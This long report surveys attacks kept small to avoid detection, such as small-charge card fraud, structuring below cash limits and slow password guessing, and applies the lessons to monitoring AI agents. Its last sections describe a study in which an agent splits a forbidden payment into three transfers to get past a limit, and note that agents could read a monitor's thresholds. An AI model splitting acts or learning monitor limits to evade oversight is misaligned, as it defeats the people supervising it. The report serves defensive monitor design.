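In March 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, asked a court in Illinois to shut down a fraud that had been running since at least 2006. The FTC's *Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010) describes more than $10 million in unauthorized charges to over 1.3 million credit and debit cards. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and the fraudsters generally charged each card only once.

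The fraudsters placed the charges through more than 100 fake companies, each with its own website and telephone number and a tax number copied from a real firm. At least 14 people in the United States, recruited through spam email, opened bank accounts and wired the money abroad. The filing lists at least 323 of these accounts.

ITBusiness.ca's *Millions plundered from unsuspecting consumers in online credit card fraud* reports that cardholders contested 78,724 of about 1.35 million charges, or just under 6%. It gives a total of $9.5 million, slightly below the FTC's figure, for an average of about $7 per charge.

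The other 94% may not have noticed the charge, or may have decided that $7 wasn't worth a phone call and a replacement card. The second group applied the expected-loss rule correctly, even if they were certain the charge was fraudulent. The rule was sensible for each victim even though the fraud took some $10 million in total, because nobody who applied it stood to lose more than $10.

The FTC believed that the fraudsters kept charges under $10 to avoid notice by both cardholders and the card companies' fraud detection programs. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITBusiness.ca that criminals knew most detection systems would miss charges that small. These claims about motive are inferences, because the FTC had not identified the people in charge, and the FTC notes that a complaint is not a ruling. But the most plausible reason for thieves with over a million card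 numbers to take so little from each one is that they expected small charges to attract less attention.

The fraud is also a good example of what Herley calls a scalable attack. Building the network of companies and accounts took a lot of work, but charging one more card cost almost nothing. The recruits' commission, advertised in the spam emails as 5–10%, rose only in proportion to the takings. In the same month, a court sentenced a California man to 70 months in prison for a similar fraud, in which he placed tens of thousands of charges of $9 to $15 on American Express cards.

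Thieves also use tiny charges for card testing, which means checking whether a stolen card number still works before they use it for something larger or sell it. The size of a test charge is almost useless for predicting the later loss, which depends on how much a thief can still charge to the card. The fraud in the FTC's case doesn't look like card testing, because the fraudsters rarely charged the same card twice and the small charges made up the whole theft.

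### Fifty-four disputes a day

A random audit of 6% of charges would catch a fraud like this quickly. If each charge had a 5.8% chance of being disputed, independently of the others, the chance that nobody disputed any of the first 100 would be about 1 in 400. Disputes averaged about 54 a day over four years. Victims were therefore spotting the fraud all along, and it continued because nobody connected their disputes in time.

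Adding up disputes by merchant would have worked much better than adding up the charges on each card, since most cards had only one. The FTC found 116 fake merchant accounts, so each averaged about 11,600 charges and 680 disputes. One payment processor, First Data, had handled 110 of the 116 and was in the best position to compare them.

Records of past thefts, including the payments firm's, may also be incomplete, since cardholders disputed only about 1 fraudulent charge in 17. If the firm discovers small thefts at the same rate, it has had 17 thefts under $50 for every one it knows about. The chance that the $40 payment is a theft then rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 1,500, even if thieves haven't changed their behavior. The firm may discover a larger or smaller share than cardholders do, because accountants checking a ledger are not much like cardholders glancing at a statement.

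Smaller frauds are even harder to count. The FTC received a little over 1,000 complaints about this one, or fewer than 1 for every 1,000 charges. At that rate, a fraud with 10,000 charges would have produced seven or eight complaints, perhaps too few for anyone to investigate. The known cases of small-charge fraud are therefore probably the ones that grew unusually large.

### The $10,000 cash limit

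The Bank Secrecy Act, a US law passed in 1970, requires banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government. This threshold is public, and criminals responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) recounts that this practice, called structuring or smurfing, had become a recognized problem by the mid-1980s. Congress outlawed it in 1986.

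The law has two defenses against structuring. The first requires banks to total a customer's cash transactions for each business day and file a report if they come to more than $10,000. This cumulative test is crude because it starts again from zero every day. A customer can deposit $9,900 a day, reaching $1 million in 102 business days, without ever triggering a report.

The second defense covers that gap by defining the crime by the customer's purpose. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, explains that structuring can involve any amount, over one or more days and at one or more institutions, if the purpose is to avoid the report. A shop that takes in $9,900 a day can therefore legally deposit that amount every day, but someone who makes the same deposits to hide $1 million is breaking the law.

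It is difficult to prove why someone split their transactions. To prove structuring, the government has to show that the person split the transactions, knew that banks must report large ones, and meant to prevent a report, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that the government also had to prove the person knew structuring was illegal. Congress then eliminated that requirement by removing the word "willfully" from the law. Structuring is illegal even if the money doesn't come from a crime.

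### Do transactions cluster below a limit?

If people split transactions to stay under a limit, there should be more transactions than expected just below it and fewer just above. Researchers can look for this pattern, called bunching, without knowing who the customers are. They estimate how many transactions of each size there would be if nobody were avoiding the limit, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the counts at sizes further from it, and compare that estimate with the actual counts.

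Jensen and colleagues looked for transactions bunched just below alert limits at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. Like many banks, Spar Nord has confidential limits above which its software may raise an alert. The researchers examined two types of transaction from 2019, about 50,000 of one and 250,000 of the other, and found no sign of bunching for either. The bank later abolished one of the limits. If customers had been keeping transactions under it, transaction sizes should have shifted afterwards, but the researchers found no significant difference between the last month of the limit and the same month a year later.

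They also tested the method on simulated data to see how much structuring it would catch. When they split 0.5% of transactions, it detected the change in both datasets. At 0.1%, it missed the change in the smaller dataset, where 0.1% was about 50 original transactions. So a few careful launderers could have gone unnoticed.

The result is good evidence that the bank's limits had not leaked widely, but much weaker evidence that its customers were not laundering money in small amounts. The method looks for extra transactions only between roughly half the limit and the limit. A launderer who didn't know the limit might keep every deposit far below it to be safe. Jensen and colleagues point out that smaller deposits require more transactions, which mean more work and expense, and that a launderer who knew the limit could avoid the unnecessary transactions.

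The results look very different when the limit is public. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, studied trades of the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum for ordinary money in summer 2020. Under new international standards, exchanges were supposed to check the identity of customers making transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Some countries adopted that limit, some required checks on every customer, and others had no rule yet.

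Trades bunched below the limit wherever it applied, except for trades of Ethereum for Japanese yen. Nershi found no significant excess of trades below 1,000 on exchanges that checked everyone or on those with no rule.

| Setting | Could customers know the limit? | Excess just below it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spar Nord, 2019 | Only if it leaked | No |
| Exchanges with checks from 1,000 dollars or euros | Yes | Yes, in most types of trade |
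| Exchanges that checked everyone | There was no limit | No |
| Exchanges with no rule | There was no limit | No |

The size of the effect is less clear than its existence. Nershi describes two to three times as many trades as expected in the 100 dollars or euros below the limit for most of the estimates, and eight times as many for trades of Bitcoin for yen. But the paper's formula divides the excess across that whole range by the average number of trades expected in a single 10-dollar band, which is a tenth of the range. By that formula, the excess over the whole range would be 20–30% in most cases and about 80% for Bitcoin and yen.

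The best evidence that the limit caused the bunching comes from the British Virgin Islands, which introduced the limit while Nershi was collecting data. Trades $10 and $50 below the limit then became more common on exchanges there, but not on unregulated exchanges. Trades did not start to cluster below other round numbers, so a general preference for round numbers doesn't explain the increase.

This evidence doesn't prove that the people avoiding the checks were criminals. Nershi notes that the check was free, happened only once and required little more than identity documents, which makes it more plausible that people avoided it to hide from the police. But some customers may have disliked handing their documents to a cryptocurrency exchange. Splitting a trade was also easy, so we can't tell from the data how many people would go to more trouble to avoid a check.

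The two studies cover different products, countries and customers, so they can't prove that secrecy explains the contrast. But they are consistent with the idea that people respond to a limit when they know exactly where it is. Defenders therefore have reason to keep the exact limit secret, even if attackers can guess the general rule.

### When investigators treated small deposits as guilt

A defender who has learned that criminals stay under a limit may start to suspect everyone who does. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, did roughly this in the early 2010s. Its criminal investigators looked for accounts with patterns of cash transactions under $10,000 and seized the money in them, usually before interviewing the owners.

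TIGTA, which oversees the IRS, reviewed a random sample of these cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. It could determine the source of the money in 278 of them. In 252 of those, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner had used it for one. Most of those 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and gas stations. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases, and in the other 231 the government kept $17.1 million.

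According to the review, investigators also did little to check their suspicions. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had considered them. A judge decided only one of the 252 cases, and the owner won because the government had missed a filing deadline. State and local agencies that helped with an investigation could receive up to 80% of what the government kept, which gave them a financial reason to pursue weak cases.

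The IRS replied that it had not broken the law, which does not distinguish between legal and illegal money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. That is correct, and some of the owners probably did split their deposits to avoid a report. But the seizures did little to disrupt criminal enterprises, the program's stated purpose. The IRS stopped pursuing most cases involving legally earned money in October 2014. Investigations leading to civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year.

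The 91% describes the cases that investigators acted on, not all honest depositors, so it is not a false alarm rate in the sense used for monitors. It also doesn't measure how often money launderers stay under $10,000, because TIGTA sampled only cases in which structuring was the main ground for the seizure. An investigation that began with drug dealing might not be in the sample.

By Bayes' rule, a deposit pattern can be fairly strong evidence of money laundering even if most businesses that show it are honest. Suppose that 1 cash business in 1,000 launders money. Half of the launderers repeatedly deposit just under $10,000, and so do 1% of the honest businesses, because their takings happen to be that size or because they dislike paperwork. The pattern is then 50 times as common among launderers as among honest businesses, but only about 1 in 21 of the businesses that show it are laundering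 money.

A 1-in-21 chance justifies spending an hour looking into a business that may be laundering hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it doesn't justify emptying the business's bank account. The IRS's main mistake was going from noticing small deposits to imposing a penalty without investigating in between. The payments firm could make the same mistake if it shut down or retrained an agent as soon as a cumulative test raised an alarm. A person should first find out where the payments went.

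### The 2025 guidance

US regulators have since moved further from treating closeness to the limit as suspicious in itself. Besides automatically reporting large cash transactions, banks must file a suspicious activity report when they have reason to suspect that transactions totaling at least $5,000 are meant to avoid reporting. In October 2025, FinCEN and the main banking regulators issued guidance that one or more transactions near $10,000 do not require such a report unless the bank has some further reason to suspect evasion.

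The guidance doesn't change the law, and banks must still design their systems to detect structuring. FinCEN said the guidance was meant to stop banks from spending resources on reports that don't help law enforcement. Treasury Under Secretary Hurley called reporting on the structuring data of legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. FinCEN and Hurley make the same arguments about scarce reviews as the discounters, and they apply them to a pattern that regulators once wanted banks to report freely.

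FinCEN's guidance tells banks that they don't have to document a decision not to file a report, which would be a bad model for monitoring AI agents. This saves work, but a bank that keeps no record of the cases it closed can't later audit a random sample of them, or notice that it has closed ten similar cases about the same customer. When a bank chooses to keep a record, FinCEN suggests that a short statement will usually be enough. The firm could write a similar statement for each dismissed alert with very little work.

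The $10,000 limit may soon rise. Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that members of both parties in Congress have pressed FinCEN to raise it, and a bill called the *STREAMLINE Act* would set it at $30,000. A customer who deposited $100 less than the new limit each business day could deposit $1 million in 34 business days instead of 102 without triggering the automatic report. Supporters can answer that banks would file far fewer reports about ordinary businesses and would still have to report suspected evasion.

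Treasury is also considering whether the rules should account for how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A long history makes it easier to tell whether a deposit is normal for that customer. An AI agent's long history is less reassuring, because a company may replace the model that runs the agent while the account and its good record stay the same.

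### A small-payment exemption with a running total

European Union payment rules exempt small payments more carefully. They usually require strong customer authentication, meaning the payer proves their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. Since September 2019, a 2018 regulation has let payment providers skip this for online payments of up to €30. The exemption stops applying once earlier payments since the last authentication exceed either €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the provider uses. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments.

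Under the rule, a €10 purchase isn't worth interrupting, as the discounters argue, but the small amount doesn't count as evidence of innocence. A thief with one stolen card can take less than €200 online in exempt payments before someone has to authenticate. The American running total resets every day regardless of what the customer has done, so an attacker can evade it by waiting, whereas the European total resets only after the customer passes a check.

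The main weakness is that the rule counts each payer's payments separately. The fraud that the FTC stopped would have stayed within these limits, because it took no more than $10 from each card and rarely charged one twice. A per-card cap protects the cardholder well but hardly restrains a thief who has a million cards. To catch that thief, the rule would also have to total the payments to each merchant.

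The payments firm could adopt a similar rule. Its agent might pay new accounts up to $40 at a time without approval until the combined payments to all new accounts reached $100, when a person would have to look at them. Anyone exploiting the rule this way could take at most $140 between checks.

The number of checks depends on how much legitimate business falls under the rule. If the agent legitimately sends $1,000 a day to new accounts in small payments, a person would have to check about ten times a day, which would use half of the firm's reviews. With a cap of $500, there would be two checks a day, and the possible loss would rise to $540. The firm can choose between these caps without estimating how many thieves there are or what size of theft they prefer. But it must make sure the agent can't pass the check itself. An agent that has the password and can read the codes sent to the company's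 phone would pass the European test every time.

### From payments to other acts

Most of this evidence concerns people who want money, and small thefts of money add up. A thousand thefts of $7 are worth as much to the thief as one of $7,000, apart from the extra work. They are also easy for a defender to total if the ledger is complete.

Many things that an AI agent might do wrong can't be added up in a single unit, as payments can. If an agent reads one confidential file, changes one permission and deletes one log entry, those acts have no total to compare with a limit. A defender can limit the number of acts, as the European rule does with its limit of five payments, but then reading a trivial file counts the same as reading the company's master password. Some acts also leave no record, so the defender can't count them.

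The financial evidence is most useful for predicting how an agent would respond to a limit it knows about. Traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges could look up the limits they faced, unlike Spar Nord's customers, who could not see the bank's. An agent working inside a company may be able to read the monitor's instructions, the code that sets its thresholds, or the notes on alerts that reviewers dismissed. Unless the company blocks access to these, the agent can learn the limits, as the traders could.

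## Do attackers keep attacks small? Evidence from computer intrusion

Intruders can keep each act small because one success can make up for thousands of failures. A card fraudster who takes $7 at a time needs about a million charges to make $7 million, but someone guessing passwords may need only one right guess. Servers also log wrong guesses, so researchers can search old records for attacks that nobody noticed at the time.

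### Port scans

Many intrusions begin with a port scan, in which an attacker tries addresses on a network to find out which ones run software worth attacking. A scan does no damage itself, but it often comes before something worse. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Stoll had tracked his intruder, blocked scanners automatically. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) reports that when the blocking failed, attackers usually broke into one of the lab's machines within hours, compared with days or weeks when it worked.

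Detectors at the time mostly counted how many addresses a visitor contacted. The laboratory's own system flagged anyone who contacted 20. Snort, a widely used detector, flagged anyone who contacted five within 60 seconds, so it could miss a slow scan entirely.

Jung and colleagues looked instead at whether each connection succeeded. Legitimate visitors usually know which machine they want, while scanners guess and often fail, since only 4.4% of the laboratory's addresses were in use. They applied Wald's sequential test, assuming that a legitimate visitor's connections succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20%. Each failure is four times as probable for a scanner, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. The test counts only the first connection to each address.

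They aimed to catch 99% of scanners with a false alarm rate of 1%, so they raised the alarm once the ratio reached 99. Three failed connections in a row bring the ratio to 64 and a fourth brings it to 256, so the fourth triggers the alarm. The table compares the three methods on one day of the laboratory's traffic.

| Method | Likely scanners flagged, out of 813 | Apparently innocent visitors flagged, out of 2,811 | Average addresses contacted before the alarm |
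|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 780 | 30 | 4.1 |
| 20 addresses | 121 | 0 | 21.4 |
| 5 addresses in 60 seconds | 91 | 57 | 14.1 |

About 85% of the likely scanners never triggered the 20-address rule. The sequential test caught nearly all of them but raised 30 false alarms, 29 of which came from web crawlers and from proxies that pass on other people's traffic.

These results probably make the test look more accurate than it is, because nobody knew for certain who was scanning. Jung and colleagues classified 692 of the 813 as likely scanners because over 80% of the addresses each one tried did not respond, and the test measures almost the same thing. They acknowledge that this argument is nearly circular.

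The comparison also leaves out the smallest cases. That day, 54,921 visitors had a failure rate above 80% and matched no known attack. All except the 692 contacted fewer than four addresses, too few for the test to classify them. Some were surely scanners, but others may have mistyped an address once and left, which also gives a failure rate of 100%.

Few of the small scans seem to have been small on purpose. The sequential test flagged 659 likely scanners that no other detector caught, except sometimes Snort. Of these, 82% made only failed web connections. Jung and colleagues suspect that they were worms, programs that spread by trying addresses all over the internet. A worm can attack thousands of networks but try only a few addresses on each, so its activity looks small to any one defender even though nobody tried to hide it.

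With known worms and similar traffic included, the test flagged about 13,900 sources in a day, compared with 122 for the laboratory's existing detector. The laboratory could not block thousands of sources a day, so Jung and colleagues suggested working out which scanners were worth blocking and perhaps ignoring those that were slow or looking for unimportant services. Ignoring such scanners is a form of discounting, and it seems reasonable when the scanner is a worm that has found nothing to infect.

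The assumption behind the test may have weakened since. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) still considered this type of detection effective, but noted that machines and services on many networks now come and go. Legitimate visitors to such a network will presumably fail to connect more often.

### Password guessing spread across many machines

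Jung and colleagues' test judged each address separately, so it could not recognise an attack divided among many addresses. By 2008, defenders were seeing such attacks against SSH, the remote login system that the XZ backdoor later targeted. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a system that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours from 138 addresses, an average of fewer than two per address.

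At that pace, an attacker looks much like a forgetful employee. Two failed logins followed by a success nearly always mean that someone mistyped a password, but in a distributed attack they may be the only sign that an attacker guessed correctly.

Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, searched eight years of login records from the Berkeley laboratory for these attacks. They first excluded conspicuous attackers, which they defined as machines that failed at least 20 times on one server within an hour without success. They set the threshold there because legitimate users rarely fail more than ten times before getting in. This removed 7,476 machines, which averaged 383 attempts each.

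They then stopped looking at individual machines and grouped all the remaining password logins into batches of 100, about five batches a day. They counted the failures in each batch, and a normal batch had about 7 failures. They ran Page's cumulative sum on each count minus 12, with an alarm threshold of 20.

If attackers add 10 failures to each batch, the average batch has 17 and adds 5 to the total. The total reaches the alarm line after about five batches, or one day, when the attackers have made around 50 guesses. The result is the same whether the guesses come from one machine or from 50.

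The paper gives an expected false alarm rate of two a year, but its figure of one in 3,720 batches works out to about one every two years. When tested on records with the attacks removed, the detector raised 12 false alarms in eight years.

An alarm shows that something is wrong but not who is responsible. Javed and Paxson discarded about three-quarters of the suspicious periods because a single machine could account for them. For the rest, they excluded users who had logged in successfully before, then looked for machines that tried the same servers or usernames. They did much of this sorting by hand. This left 99 suspected distributed attacks. Nine were false alarms, and they grouped the other 90 into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 machines. They mistook only 37 innocent machines for attackers.

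All 35 campaigns would have looked harmless to a detector on any one server, because the attacking machines averaged about two attempts per server per hour. Most would have stood out in a count of each attacking machine's attempts across the whole laboratory. The text identifies three campaigns that would not have stood out even in that count, and a table of all the campaigns marks a fourth. One of the three, in autumn 2009, used 1,734 machines, each making about six attempts an hour.

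Another of the three, in September 2008, appears to have targeted the laboratory specifically. Its 88 machines tried six usernames, all belonging to real users, and did not appear in records from four other sites. At least 16 of the other campaigns did appear elsewhere, which suggests that those attackers were trying passwords across much of the internet.

The other sites included two decoy servers in Norway run by Peter Hansteen. *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) describes a network of password-guessing machines that apparently kept breaking into computers for several years, even after some media coverage.

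How common the quiet attacks were depends on the measure. Loud guessers made most of the attempts, but more machines took part in the quiet campaigns (9,306) than in the loud guessing (7,476). There were only about four quiet campaigns a year.

Two of the 35 campaigns led to break-ins, and as far as Javed and Paxson could tell, the laboratory never noticed one of the two. The study can't show whether quiet guessing works better than loud guessing, because it counted guessers as loud only if they had a burst of failures and no success. The count of 35 is a minimum, because the researchers set the detector to limit undetected guessing to about 45 attempts a day, and slower campaigns could have escaped it.

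### The intrusion at Microsoft

Javed and Paxson inferred from the pattern of attempts that attackers were coordinating. In a case Microsoft investigated, it could also identify the attacker. The company discovered in January 2024 that intruders had been reading its corporate email. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

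The group had guessed the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), it tried only a limited number of accounts, made few attempts on each to avoid detection and automatic lockouts, and sent its traffic through home internet connections. It then used an old test application with high-level access to reach the company's mailboxes.

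A monitor could have discounted this attack because the attackers made few guesses, and also because the account looked unimportant. The account mattered because of what attackers could reach through it. Microsoft now advises customers to review which accounts and applications hold powerful permissions, and to check most closely any that nobody uses or recognises.

Microsoft found the intrusion by reviewing records of email activity and using what it already knew about the group. It warned that searching for known malicious IP addresses was not enough, because the group changed addresses often and shared them with legitimate users. Detailed logs were therefore valuable even though the initial password guesses had not led Microsoft to stop the attack.

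In February 2024, after Microsoft had exposed it, the same group increased some of its activity, including password guessing, by as much as tenfold from an already large volume in January, according to *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024). The group may have had less to gain from hiding once it was exposed. If so, defenders cannot learn a fixed attack size even for a single attacker.

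Other password guessers have been even harder to notice. In October 2024 Microsoft described a network of compromised home and small-office devices that made only one attempt per account per day in about 80% of cases. Counting failed logins on each account would reveal almost nothing, but the total across all accounts could stand out at a small organisation. At the Berkeley laboratory, one guess a day on each of 1,000 accounts would have tripled login attempts. At a company with a million logins a day, the same 1,000 guesses would add only 0.1%, so the company would need to count something narrower, such as failures from locations that the account's owner had never used.

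### When average volume is the wrong measure

A denial-of-service attack is an attempt to make a system unusable, typically by flooding it with traffic. Volume seems the natural measure of such an attack, and defenders have often looked for senders with unusually high traffic rates.

Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003), in *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, showed that attacks with a low average rate can also do serious harm. In one experiment over the internet, attack traffic averaging 0.9 megabits per second cut a victim's connection from 9.8 to 1.2 megabits per second, a loss more than nine times the attacker's average rate. The traffic came in short bursts, and the victim's software responded to each one by slowing down for much longer than the burst lasted.

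Adding up the volume would not have solved this problem, because the total was also small. A defender would do better measuring traffic over much shorter periods, or measuring the harm directly by checking how well legitimate connections are working. Similarly, a total in dollars would not help detect an agent that briefly blocked other software at critical moments.

This experiment shows what an attacker could do, not what attackers usually do, so it can't help to estimate how common small attacks are.

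### Target: too small or too many?

*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, gives the most detailed public timeline of the theft from Target, where nobody acted on an alert about the attackers' malware. The report is based on press coverage and outside experts' analyses, and was written before Target had finished its own investigation.

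The attackers entered Target's network on November 12, using a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Between November 15 and 28 they put card-stealing software on a small number of store tills, and by November 30 they had installed it on most of the tills. The committee's timeline describes the earlier period as a test. An alert during those two weeks would have concerned a minor incident, because the major loss came later.

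Around November 28, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behavior on one of its servers. On November 30 the attackers installed software there to send the stolen data out, and a newer detection system, made by FireEye, raised urgent alerts. It raised more when the attackers updated the software on December 2 and 3. Data began leaving on December 2 and continued for about two weeks. Target's managers testified that they learned of the theft on December 12, from the Department of Justice. The thieves took details of 40 million payment cards and personal information about as many as 70 million customers.

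None of this suggests that anyone at Target thought the attack was too small to be real. The system had marked the alerts as urgent, but their generic name, "malware.binary", did not indicate how much was at stake. The Senate Commerce Committee staff thought employees might have taken the alerts for false alarms if the system raised alarms often, but the staff did not establish how often it did.

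If reviewers are dismissing alerts because the acts look minor, the defender should reconsider how much weight to give size. But when reviewers are overwhelmed, the defender has to cut the number of alerts, perhaps by discounting some minor ones. The Target case therefore supports discounting minor alerts at least as much as it supports the opposing view.

Target could also have combined the alerts for each machine. Two separate products had flagged the same server within a few days, one of them repeatedly. A ranking that counts alerts per machine, like the best one Uetz and colleagues tested, should have moved this server towards the top of the queue, however many unrelated false alarms there were.

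A company can also let software act before anyone reviews the alert. FireEye's system could have deleted the malicious files automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. Automatic deletion makes sense where a mistake is easy to reverse, but is harder to justify where one could shut down a shop's tills.

### Loud and fast attacks

Many attackers make little effort to keep their attacks small. Ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, so the attacker makes the attack known in order to collect the money. Machine Herald's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), an article written by a language model, says that 48% of breaches involved ransomware, citing the annual breach report from the telecommunications company Verizon. That report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

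Intruders also change how they get in. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point 2026 industry wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of software flaws, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Credential abuse fell to 13% (Insurance Journal, 2026). These figures describe how intruders got in, not how much detectable activity the intruders produced. But they limit what defenders can learn from the password studies today, because an attacker who exploits a flaw may need only one attempt, leaving no series of failures to add up.

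Mandiant, a Google company that investigates breaches, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got themselves hired under false pretences. A long stay does not necessarily mean small acts, however. Some of the intruders who lasted longest were in devices at the edge of the network that usually don't record the information defenders need (Mandiant, 2026), so there may have been no alert to dismiss.

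Even if few intrusions last long, those few can make up a large share of the intrusions in progress on a given day. Suppose that 90 of every 100 intrusions last 14 days and the other 10 last 122 days. The short ones add up to 1,260 days and the long ones to 1,220, so on an average day about half of the intrusions in progress are long ones.

The published counts also include only the breaches that somebody found. Victims nearly always discover ransomware, because the attacker tells them, but a company whose email is quietly copied for months may never find out. The true share of quiet intrusions is therefore probably higher than the published share, though nobody can tell from the reports how much higher.

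Even so, those who discount small alerts are right that a profile of large attacks fits much of what defenders see. For example, it would have caught the 7,476 loud guessers at Berkeley. That is a reason to give small alerts lower priority, but not to ignore them.

A high-impact attack may also begin with a small intrusion. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Security Point Break (2026). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which a user's computer picked up malicious software from a website and a second group was active on it about 70 minutes later. That group then destroyed the victim's backups and installed ransomware. The article warns that defenders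 who look only for high-impact activity may be unable to detect the low-impact first step.

This speed is a problem for cumulative tests and random audits too. The payments firm's test needed nine days to catch a thief taking $100 a day, and an audit chosen at the end of the day would come hours too late for a 70-minute attack. Defenders need to review some small alerts immediately, and should choose which ones based on what tends to follow them. If ransomware would cost a company $1 million and a prompt $5 review would prevent it, reviewing that type of alert pays for itself as long as more than 1 in 200,000 lead to ransomware.

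### Searching complete logs

None of these sources gives the share of all intrusions that stay small. Breach reports cover the intrusions that defenders noticed, and case studies such as Microsoft's describe attacks serious enough to investigate. To measure the share, researchers would have to search complete logs for attacks, as Javed and Paxson did, including activity that no monitor flagged at the time, using methods that don't depend on the size of any single act.

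Attackers are easier to identify on decoy servers, which have no legitimate users who might forget their passwords. *Mining Threat Intelligence from Billion-scale* (2020) analyses 11 billion attack attempts recorded over 1,000 days by a decoy system imitating about 65,000 machines. The attempts came from 4.5 million addresses, an average of about 2,400 each. If an address spread that many attempts evenly, it would try about one in every 27 machines, once each. The same attacker can therefore be obvious to someone watching the whole system and almost invisible to someone watching one machine. But decoys can't show how often low-volume attacks succeed against real users, or how they compare with attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

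Researchers searching real logs would have to count loud attacks as well as quiet ones to work out what share were quiet. They should report attempts, machines, campaigns and break-ins separately, because the answer at Berkeley depended so much on which was counted. They could estimate how many attacks they missed by adding simulated attacks of various sizes to the old logs and checking how many the search found, much as Jensen and colleagues tested their method on simulated money laundering. If the search found 20 quiet campaigns and half of the simulated quiet ones, the true number would be around 40, provided that the simulations resembled the real campaigns.

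One laboratory's records from 2005 to 2012 can't settle the question for other organisations today, so several would have to repeat the search. They would also need to keep their logs long enough, because the median espionage case goes undetected for 122 days. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days will have lost the beginning of more than half of these cases by the time it detects them.

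## What AI monitors and their operators do with weak alerts

Keeping an attack small helps the attacker only if monitors pay too little attention to small acts. It is still unclear whether AI monitors do. On one 2026 benchmark, monitors noticed most attacks but rated them too low. In several other experiments, monitors instead treated too many innocent acts as suspicious.

### A forbidden payment split into three

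*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the payments firm's problem. In one of its four tests, an AI agent is not allowed to transfer $9,500, so it makes three transfers of $3,100 with harmless messages in between, much as people split up cash deposits to stay under a bank's limit.

The agent's official task is to read a user's emails, work out how much she owes each of her friends, and pay them. The monitor sees the agent's tool calls and their results but not its private reasoning, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. In the other three tests, the agent pays an email address with one letter wrong, pays the wrong person, or spends from a budget category that the user had ruled out. The researchers padded the records with irrelevant emails and file searches until the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens. They also made an innocent version of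 each record, which for the split payment meant removing the three transfers.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read whole records at once, the gap between the average scores for bad and innocent records was reasonable in the shorter records but shrank to nearly zero beyond 50,000 tokens. The gap shrank most in the split payment and misspelled address tests. In the other two tests, it was small at every length.

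A gap of zero can mean that the monitor gives everything a low score, which would be a form of discounting, or that it gives everything a high score. Yang and colleagues mainly attribute it to high scores. On records longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors scored innocent records higher than bad ones. They think that a model that can't keep track of a long record either rates it as suspicious by default or refuses to judge it.

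The experiment doesn't show monitors approving small payments too readily. But thefts can also be missed when a monitor scores honest payments too high. If a firm reviews only the 20 highest-scoring alerts a day, honest payments can take up those places and leave real thefts unreviewed.

Operators can also lose an alert when the monitor refuses to judge a record. In the split-payment test, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every record of up to 40,000 tokens and 80–87% of the longer ones, often because it mistook the request to evaluate the transfers for a request to help launder money. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tried to use two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, to review records of agents misbehaving, but both declined. An operator has to decide in advance how to treat a refusal. If it counts as a low score, attacks in refused records will go unnoticed,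 but if it counts as an alarm, it could flood reviewers when the model also refuses innocent records.

### The two-stage ledger

Yang and colleagues restored much of the gap by dividing the work between two models. The first reads the whole record in a neutral role, such as a log parser, and extracts a short ledger of relevant facts. For the split payment, the ledger lists repeated payments with their recipients and amounts. The second model sees only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. Beyond 50,000 tokens, this method kept the gap above 1.5 points in most tests, and the neutral role prevented the refusals.

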